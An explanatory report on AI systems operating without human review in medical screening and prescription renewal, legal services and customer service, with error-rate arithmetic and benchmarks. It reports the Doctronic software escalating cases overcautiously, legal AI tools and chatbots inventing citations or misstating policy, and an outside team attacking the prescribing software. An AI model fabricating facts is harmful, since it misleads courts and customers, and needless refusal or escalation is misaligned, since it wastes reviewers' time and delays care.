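The software met both targets, with a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. Because only 198 patients had the disease, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 82%. The software also gave no result for about 4% of patients, who would need an ordinary examination.

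A specialist will discover the system's false alarms at the next appointment, but nobody checks its negative results, and about 4% of the patients it cleared had the disease. This is tolerable mainly because the damage usually develops slowly and the patient should be tested again in a year. Human examiners miss cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors caught between a third and three-quarters of cases.

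The FDA kept IDx-DR's operating domain very narrow. The system was for adults 22 or older who had diabetes, had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and were photographed with one model of camera. It was not for pregnant patients or people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, and it was not designed to detect other eye diseases.

The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for wrong results when clinics use the system as authorised, and carries malpractice insurance to cover it. With most diagnostic software, a doctor checks the output and is responsible for the decision. Nobody at the clinic is qualified to check this system's output, so few clinics would have reason to accept the liability.

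Even so, uptake was slow. Kevin Wu and colleagues reported in NEJM AI in 2023 that a large database of US insurance claims contained only about 15,000 claims for automated retinal exams by the middle of that year, although about 38 million Americans have diabetes. Claims miss some tests, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. Patients do not seem to be refusing the exams. In a 2024 trial with 164 young people, everyone offered an automated exam at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. Even with regulatory permission, clinics still have to buy a camera, find staff time and get paid for the test.

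### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested whether software could make most of the second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. On the more suspicious images, they also had the software's marks to guide them.

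| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. More detection isn't always a benefit, because some cancers would never have caused harm, and 23 of the 76 extra cases were still confined to the milk ducts. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better measure of what screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out a 20% increase, which it narrowly did. It therefore shows that AI-supported screening is about as good as standard screening at avoiding missed cancers,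 but not that it is better.

A radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The trial therefore supports removing the second reader from most cases, but it did not test the software reading mammograms alone. Removing the remaining radiologist could have a much larger effect, since they may have caught cancers in images the software scored as low risk.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has a plan for removing the last human check from a treatment decision. In January 2026 Doctronic, an online health company, began using AI to renew prescriptions for people in the state. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the service for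 12 months.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against records in Surescripts, a prescription network, and asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. If the records show a different dose, the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, the software must refer the request to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review.

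The agreement lists 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances. Fortune (2026) reports that it also excludes injectables and drugs for ADHD and pain management, though this can't mean all painkillers, because ibuprofen, naproxen and several others are on the list. The list also includes vitamin E and melatonin, for which a mistaken renewal would rarely matter much. But it also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. A single error rate for all 192 drugs would be a poor measure of the risk from these three.

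Doctors are meant to step back in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

Unattended operation would begin in Phase Two, when a patient could collect the drug before a doctor had seen the case. Fortune and *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describe a longer first phase, with 250 renewals in each class of drug. The list has nine classes, so this would mean 2,250 reviews instead of 250 in total.

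Neither number would be enough to conclude that serious errors are rare. By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 250 patients would put the upper limit on the error rate at 1.2%, or one in 83. If reviews of 250 renewals in every drug class found none, the overall limit would fall to about 0.13%, but the limit for blood thinners alone would still be 1.2%. The later reviews would add evidence, but only after patients had received the drugs.

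Doctronic's malpractice insurance covers the AI and, according to Fortune, holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor. Under the agreement, injured patients can still sue the company. But Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Slides from the State of Utah list later changes to the service's terms to clarify liability.

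### How often the doctors agreed

Before the launch, Doctronic's most striking figure was that its AI's treatment plans aligned with clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors included the company's founders. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases. Urgent care is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug.

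The pilot's own results are more relevant, and they are lower. The figures below are per 100 requests, calculated from the state's data for the first five months, as reported by TechTarget.

| Software's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Escalate to a doctor | 28 | 19.3 | 8.7 |

Doctors who disagreed with a renewal wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result, and those who disagreed with an escalation thought the software had been too cautious. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, but nearly a third of the escalated cases took up a doctor's time without good reason.

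The safety risk lies in the 6.5 renewals, because in Phase Two they would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Most would probably have done no harm. In its early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy rated the disagreements it had seen as "minor-to-moderate" risk at most and said it had heard of no serious safety incidents. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If that holds up, some of the 9% disagreement reflects ordinary differences between doctors, which even a perfect system could not avoid.

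These results are still weak evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small, that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and that the state has begun an independent review. The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might never learn of it and would then agree with a bad decision. A better test would have a second doctor interview a sample of the same patients from scratch.

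Access to medical records might reveal some of these omissions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examines whether to require it, weighing the benefits against how little information doctors themselves often have when they renew a prescription. The state's slides list improved requirements for records among its later changes.

### The doctors' objections

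Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient, for example to adjust the dose or check for new drug interactions.

The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the service was already operating at the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every decision. This is a good answer about Phase One, but it doesn't address what happens when the doctor stops reviewing renewals in advance, which is the part of the plan that most needs defending. The state did say the software must show consistent safety before moving to the next phase, so treating 250 patients would not be enough by itself.

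Becker's Hospital Review reports that other critics worry that people with substance use disorders could manipulate such a system and that it could miss subtle signs a doctor would notice. An outside team hired to attack the software found potential weaknesses, but the state's AI office thinks the safeguards largely protect ordinary users and notes that hard stops block controlled substances. Mello worries about "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without repeating the scrutiny it first received.

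By October 2026 the pilot was still not operating unattended. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that a doctor had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The state had also removed either one drug from the list, according to its slides, or two, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

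Utah has approved more pilots. August AI will handle refills much as Doctronic does, with prescribers at first reviewing them in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla Health will let software choose a new treatment, but only from eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that a doctor will check prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 afterwards. Wrongly prescribing an acne cream is much less dangerous than wrongly prescribing a blood thinner, so Nolla's pilot is arguably the safer test of unattended prescribing, even though starting a drug is normally a bigger decision than renewing one. Nolla also met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

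### The arithmetic of handing cases over

Utah's later phases would divide the work, with software deciding most cases and doctors deciding the rest. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how to calculate the reliability of such an arrangement. Suppose software handles a share c of cases alone and gets a fraction s of them right. Reviewers handle the others and get a fraction a right. Total reliability is then

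R = cs + (1 − c)a

Researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits. Each audit asks a question about a patient's records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers and states how confident it is. Answers above a confidence threshold are accepted, and the rest are treated as if they went to a human reviewer. No one reviewed them, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% right.

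They used half of the cases to choose each agent's threshold and the other half to test it. To qualify, an agent and its reviewers needed a combined reliability with a 95% lower confidence bound of at least 76%. The table shows four of the agents. The middle column is calculated from the formula and the published results.

| Agent | Correct with no review | Sent to reviewers | Correct among answers left alone (s) | Total reliability (R) | Lower bound |
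|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 83.8% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 74.5% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | – | 90% (assumed) | 90% (assumed) |

For Sonnet 5, c is 0.704, so R = 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.856. GPT-5.4 was just as accurate on its own, but its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. It would need a third more human review and still be less reliable. GLM-5.2 was the most accurate of the four but failed to qualify, because its result depended almost entirely on its own answers and the test was too small to show that they were good enough. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different levels of confidence, and the only threshold that worked sent everything to a person.

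Across all 16 agents, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A buyer therefore could not use an accuracy ranking to tell which agents are good at picking out the cases to hand over.

The example's 76% target would let almost a quarter of audits be wrong, which few hospitals would accept. With a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of its cases to reviewers. No arrangement could achieve a success rate above 90%, because that was the rate assumed for the human reviewers.

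That assumption is also doubtful, since an agent is likely to hand over the hard cases. If reviewers got only 70% of the cases handed over by Sonnet 5 right, total reliability would fall from 85.6% to about 80%. Reviewers who can see the agent's answer may also accept it too readily, as people supervising reliable automation often do. The basic formula gives every error equal weight, although Chatrath and colleagues allow users to add a separate limit on severe errors.

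The same arithmetic gives the limit of what escalation could achieve in Utah. If a doctor's agreement counts as success, the share of cases the software decides alone (c) is 0.72 and its success rate on them (s) is 0.91. Even if doctors handled every escalated case perfectly, total reliability would be 0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 = 93.5%. Better doctors could not raise it further, because they would not see errors in the cases the software decided alone until it was too late. To reach 99% with s unchanged, the software could decide only 11% of cases alone. To decide more, it would have to get better at deciding cases or at recognising which ones to hand over.

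Google researchers showed in 2016 that software could detect diabetic eye disease in photographs about as well as eye doctors. IDx-DR began giving results without a doctor's reading in 2018, but this was still a narrow service in late 2026. Doctronic's software made its first renewal decisions for patients in Utah in January 2026, but it had not begun unattended service by October. The first 12 months of Doctronic's agreement ended on October 24, with one extension of up to a year available.

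## Law: research tools, false citations and a regulated AI firm

Doctronic had doctors check its software's decisions, but DoNotPay, an online subscription company, sold legal documents for years without any lawyer checking them. It advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer", and its chief executive, Joshua Browder, said he wanted to replace the $200 billion legal industry with artificial intelligence. For $36 every two months, subscribers could contest a parking ticket, draft a contract or prepare a small claim.

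The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, described a much cruder product in its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase about it. The chatbot invited questions but gave the same irrelevant reply to all of them. It produced a half-page letter that repeated the phrase and demanded money. Another feature supposedly checked a firm's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address.

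The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay's employees had never tested the accuracy of most of its legal features, and that the company had hired no lawyers to test them. Browder still planned to have the software tell a defendant in court what to say. He dropped the plan in early 2023 after state bar associations threatened him, according to Gizmodo's *DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over 'World's First Robot Lawyer'*.

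In January 2025, the FTC (2025) approved the final order, which required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay admitted no liability and said the case concerned a few hundred customers of discontinued services, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The order bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence, but doesn't ban robot lawyers. DoNotPay should have gathered that evidence before it started selling the service.

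### How a model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Legal citations follow a standard pattern of two names, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page and a year, so a model that has learned the pattern can produce a citation for a case that doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks such errors, says in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to check whether a citation is real is to look it up.

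Legal publishers tried to solve this with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database for relevant documents, then gives them to the model along with the question. The model can work from the text of a case instead of what it imperfectly retained from training, and the answer can link to the source. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", where a hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.

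A link to a real case proves only that the case exists. The search may return a decision from the wrong court, or one that a higher court has since overruled. The model may also misread the right decision, for instance by mistaking the losing side's argument for the ruling. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked LexisNexis's tool about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered a real case by another judge, probably because one party was named William Luther. In another answer, it presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

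These errors are harder to catch than invented cases because a lawyer can check that a case exists with a quick search, but has to read it to discover that it contradicts the claim it is cited to support.

### Testing the research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools on 202 questions in the spring of 2024. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the law of a particular place or a recent legal change, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption for the tool to correct.

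Graders with legal expertise read every answer. They marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its key claims. Another grader, who had not seen the first marks, agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48. The last column below is calculated from the published results.

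| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a complete answer, which is why its hallucination rate was as low as Lexis+ AI's. When it did give a complete answer, it was wrong nearly half the time, so the hallucination rate alone makes it look safer than it was.

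Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. If errors were equally likely in every word, a tool with Lexis+ AI's 17% error rate would reach about 26% at Westlaw's length. Length might therefore explain about half of the difference between their error rates.

The test had no human benchmark because no lawyers answered the same questions. The rates apply only to this mix of questions, which may be harder than a lawyer's ordinary work. The products tested are also now old, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the researchers finished testing the first.

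Court records show that newer legal tools still produce errors, but they don't show how often. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. Charlotin compared legal tech vendors' past and present marketing and found that most had overclaimed and later backed away from those claims, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

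### Mata v. Avianca and the cases since

The best-known case began with a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. His lawyers' research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT instead. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

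Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of such decisions. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The first two counts below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from Charlotin's page, and the latest from Vaquill.

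| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Reports on the trend seem to conflict. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports new research showing that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both could be right if cases peaked early in the year. The steady rate of additions doesn't establish the trend, because Charlotin sometimes adds decisions long after courts issue them. That delay could also make the counts for the most recent months too low. The rapid growth of 2025 seems to have ended, but it is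 too early to say that the problem is shrinking.

The count can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings involve AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. If lawyers used AI in twice as many filings and the share with false citations halved, the count would stay the same.

It also can't show which tools are more reliable. Among the 587 American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill finds a named tool in only 117. About 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. The Straits Times article says Charlotin's data suggest that specialised tools are more reliable, but to conclude that, we would need to know how many filings lawyers prepare with each tool.

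The mix of recorded errors is probably skewed as well, because courts can spot an invented case much more easily than a misdescribed one. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misdescriptions are probably more common than these figures suggest.

### Why the duty to check did not prevent this

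Of the 1,492 American cases in the database, 885 involve people representing themselves. They have no law licence to lose and may not have access to legal research tools to check citations.

Lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they file, yet Vaquill counted 4 American cases of lawyers filing false citations in 2023, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. The duty makes lawyers responsible for false citations, but it does not ensure that anyone reads the cases cited. In a Louisiana lawsuit described by The Straits Times, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

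The clerk had already warned him, so ignorance is a poor explanation for that case. Charlotin's data suggest time pressure instead. Checking a brief properly means opening and reading every case it cites, which can take up much of the time the software saved.

Experience can also wrongly convince lawyers that checking citations is unnecessary. If a tool gets one citation in 100 wrong, about 26% of briefs with 30 citations will contain an error (1 − 0.99^30), so a lawyer who skips the check will still file a clean brief roughly three times in four. Each clean brief makes the next check seem less necessary, much as drivers relax when supervising a car that rarely makes mistakes. A lawyer who signs a brief without reading it has turned assisted operation into unattended operation, even if court rules are written on the assumption that a lawyer is supervising the tool.

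Some judges, who are supposed to provide the last check, have made the same mistake. In October 2026 an appeals court removed a federal judge in Mississippi from a case, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The judge had issued an order, drafted by a law clerk with AI, that contained a nonexistent decision, made-up extracts from a law and statements by fictitious people.

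### Garfield.Law: a narrow service with named solicitors

In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised its first AI-based law firm, Garfield.Law. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* lists the firm's opening prices as £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter before legal action and £50 for the documents that start a claim.

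The SRA checked how the firm would control the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. It described several limits on what the software can do:

- It cannot propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models.
- It takes a step only after the client has approved it.
- Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance.
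- Claims received closer oversight during the launch.

The first limit prevents the kind of error recorded in Charlotin's database. It restricts Garfield relatively little, because a simple debt claim usually depends on an invoice, a sum and a date, but a firm that argued appeals could not work under it.

Client approval is a weaker safeguard. A business owner can see that an invoice number is wrong but may not notice a legal mistake. The person accused of owing the money has not approved anything and could face a claim for a debt they had good reason to dispute.

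Garfield's co-founder, Philip Young, says in Thomas (2026, *Future of law*) that a lawyer reviews each document created with a language model before it goes out. Fixed, programmed rules control the process, and the model works within them. Young says that his lawyers rarely need to change anything and that the human reviewer may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

He may be right, but he gives no count of documents reviewed or corrected. A low correction rate could mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers have stopped looking closely. Garfield could find out which by inserting known errors into some drafts and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

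The firm has a strong financial reason to remove the reviewer. If a lawyer's time cost £100 an hour, five minutes spent checking a £7.50 letter would cost the firm £8.33.

In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second firm, LawFairy, which assesses whether people qualify for visas, sponsorship or citizenship. Like Garfield, it relies on programmed rules, which suit questions with objective criteria. It flags matters of judgement for human input, such as whether an applicant is credible. Sönke Lund, a lawyer at the Spanish firm ECIJA, warns in Thomas's article that such a system might miss an exception. The software would then decide a case it should have referred to a human. Thomas found no other country that had authorised firms of this kind by April 2026.

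In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, probably the best-known demonstration of AI in law. DoNotPay was already generating legal letters without a lawyer's review by June 2021, but it had no evidence that they were sound. Garfield became the first regulated service in 2025, and both a client and a lawyer checked its documents. By the latest accounts in 2026, LawFairy came closest to providing legal services unattended, but only for routine immigration questions. At that point, American courts still held lawyers responsible for every citation they filed.

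## Customer service: companies that let AI agents answer alone

A company can generally let an AI agent answer its customers without official approval, whereas Doctronic needed Utah's agreement and Garfield needed a regulator's authorisation. Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, began using an AI agent this way on a large scale in early 2024, with an assistant built on OpenAI's models.

### Klarna's claims

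OpenAI lists the results Klarna claimed for its assistant's first month. CX Dive (2025), a trade publication on customer service, reports Klarna's later figures.

| | First month, early 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work done by the assistant | Two-thirds of service chats | Two-thirds of all inquiries (May) |
| Equivalent in full-time staff | 700 | 853 (November) |
| Customer satisfaction | On par with human agents | On par with human agents (November) |
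| Repeat inquiries | Down 25% | Down 25% since launch (May) |
| Speed | Under 2 minutes to resolve a problem, compared with 11 | Response times improved by 82% (May) |
| Money | $40 million more profit expected in 2024 | $60 million saved (November) |

The figures for May 2025 closely resemble the first month's. A fall from 11 minutes to 2 is a cut of 82%, and the other two figures are identical. Klarna may have been repeating its original results, in which case they are no evidence of how the assistant performed in its second year.

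None of these figures is an error rate. A chat counts towards the assistant's share even if the customer gives up, and customers who give up may not ask again, which would reduce repeat inquiries. Equal satisfaction doesn't prove equal quality either. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that simple questions go to the AI and harder ones to people. If customers are equally happy with both, the AI may be doing worse than people would on the same simple questions.

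The claim about 700 staff is hard to reconcile with the other reported figures. The assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month. At 11 minutes each, they would have taken about 420,000 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 2,600 people. Perhaps the 11 minutes included waiting time, or human agents handled several chats at once. Either would be reasonable, but outsiders can't check the assumptions behind the 700 figure.

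### What the accounts show

Klarna's accounts are better evidence, because investors and regulators rely on them. According to Fintech Takes, a financial newsletter that examined the document Klarna filed before selling shares in the United States, customer service and operations cost the company $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. These costs fell by 16% in the year before the assistant's launch and by 15% in the year of the launch, so something other than the assistant must explain at least the first fall.

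CX Dive reports that Klarna's service and operations costs then rose again, to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025 from $42 million a year earlier. But the number of active customers grew by 32% over the same period, so the cost per customer fell by about 10%. This is consistent with Klarna's claim that the assistant saves money, but also with several other explanations.

Klarna also credits AI with helping it halve its headcount between late 2022 and late 2025 while its revenue doubled. The headcount figure covers the whole company, which had stopped hiring for over a year and let staff leave without replacing them. *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg interview in The Star, reports that the company had also moved more of its work to outside contractors. Headcounts usually exclude contractors, and Klarna was still paying for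 "the few thousand human agents" employed by other firms more than a year after the assistant took over most of the chats.

By the third quarter of 2026, Klarna had 122 million active customers and quarterly revenue of just over $1 billion (Klarna, 2026). Klarna's growth suggests that the assistant hasn't driven customers away in large numbers, but it is weak evidence of how often the assistant gives a wrong answer.

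### Hiring people again

After the announcement in February 2024, shares in the call-centre company Teleperformance fell sharply. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant seemed to have fundamentally changed how Klarna hired. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He promised customers would always be able to reach a person.

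Klarna had only begun a pilot with two new agents, who logged in from home when they wanted to work, and hoped that people like them would eventually replace its outsourced staff. This would replace one group of human agents with another, and did not require taking any work away from the AI assistant. Many people still took Siemiatkowski's remarks as an admission that the AI had failed, and he clarified them within two weeks, as March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

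Leggett is harsher, calling Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment." She says that customers complained of generic answers and found that the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions, and that Klarna laid off experienced staff who knew how the company worked. Her account is an informed outsider's opinion and includes no count of complaints, but it fits what Siemiatkowski said about quality.

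The two accounts are compatible if the assistant answers simple questions well and complicated ones badly. In that case, Klarna's difficulty was partly that the assistant didn't pass enough of the complicated questions to human staff. As with the clinical audits, the reliability of the whole service depends on whether the software hands over the cases it would get wrong. An assistant that keeps trying to resolve a difficult case can leave the customer worse off than one that transfers it after the first question.

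### Who pays for a wrong answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within a week. Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot had linked to the airline's page on bereavement fares, which described the policy correctly.

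In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for information from its chatbot, an argument the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

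Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that the tribunal's ruling is not a court decision but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the software may well have been much simpler than Klarna's, but the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the technology.

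The reasoning depends on whether the company took reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot, measured its error rate and corrected known mistakes might therefore have a better defence than Air Canada, which produced no such evidence.

Moffatt recovered the money only after saving a screenshot, exchanging emails with the airline for months and bringing a claim without a lawyer. The decision came 15 months after the conversation. Most people would not do this for a few hundred dollars, and many would never discover that the answer was wrong. If 1% of the conversations in the Klarna assistant's first month contained a wrong answer, that would be 23,000 wrong answers, and very few would reach a tribunal. Companies are legally liable for such errors, but customers probably bear most of the cost, which gives companies less reason to prevent them than the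 law might suggest.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers can measure errors directly if they control the conversation. In June 2024, researchers at Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents, published *τ-bench*, a test of such agents (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). One language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent under test talks to this customer, consults a set of company rules and uses software tools to look up or alter records. A program then compares the database with the correct final state, so an agent that refunds the wrong amount fails even if it was polite.

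Comparing databases is a strict and easy way to grade actions, but on its own it would have missed Air Canada's mistake, because the chatbot gave bad advice without changing any booking.

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of repeated success. AI developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

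pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time looks almost perfect on pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (1 − 0.1^5 = 0.99999), but mediocre on pass^5, the chance that all five succeed (0.9^5 = 0.59). The pass^5 calculation is the same as for a task with five steps, each with a 90% chance of success.

Pass@k is a fair measure when something can check the attempts and keep a good one. Customer service usually has no such check. If five passengers ask for the same refund, each gets one attempt, and a correct answer to one passenger does not help the others.

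The best models of mid-2024, such as GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. On the online shop tasks, their chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%.

The choice of measure can also hide differences between products. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) cites the APIFlow-Bench test, where scores spanned 7 percentage points when agents had to succeed in at least one of five attempts, but 44 points when they had to succeed in all five. A buyer who saw only the first set of scores might conclude that the choice of agent hardly mattered.

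### Four kinds of reliability

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that τ-bench measures only how consistently an agent performs when a task is repeated under identical conditions. It does not test reworded requests or tools that break, which also matter in a real service. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) included both in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The researchers, all at Princeton University, drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in all.

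| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Run each task five times and compare the results, the actions taken and the resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Reword each task five ways, make tools fail with a probability of 20%, and change data formats and names |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Ask the agent after each task how confident it is |
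| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Have an AI judge look for violations, such as an incorrect refund or a skipped identity check |

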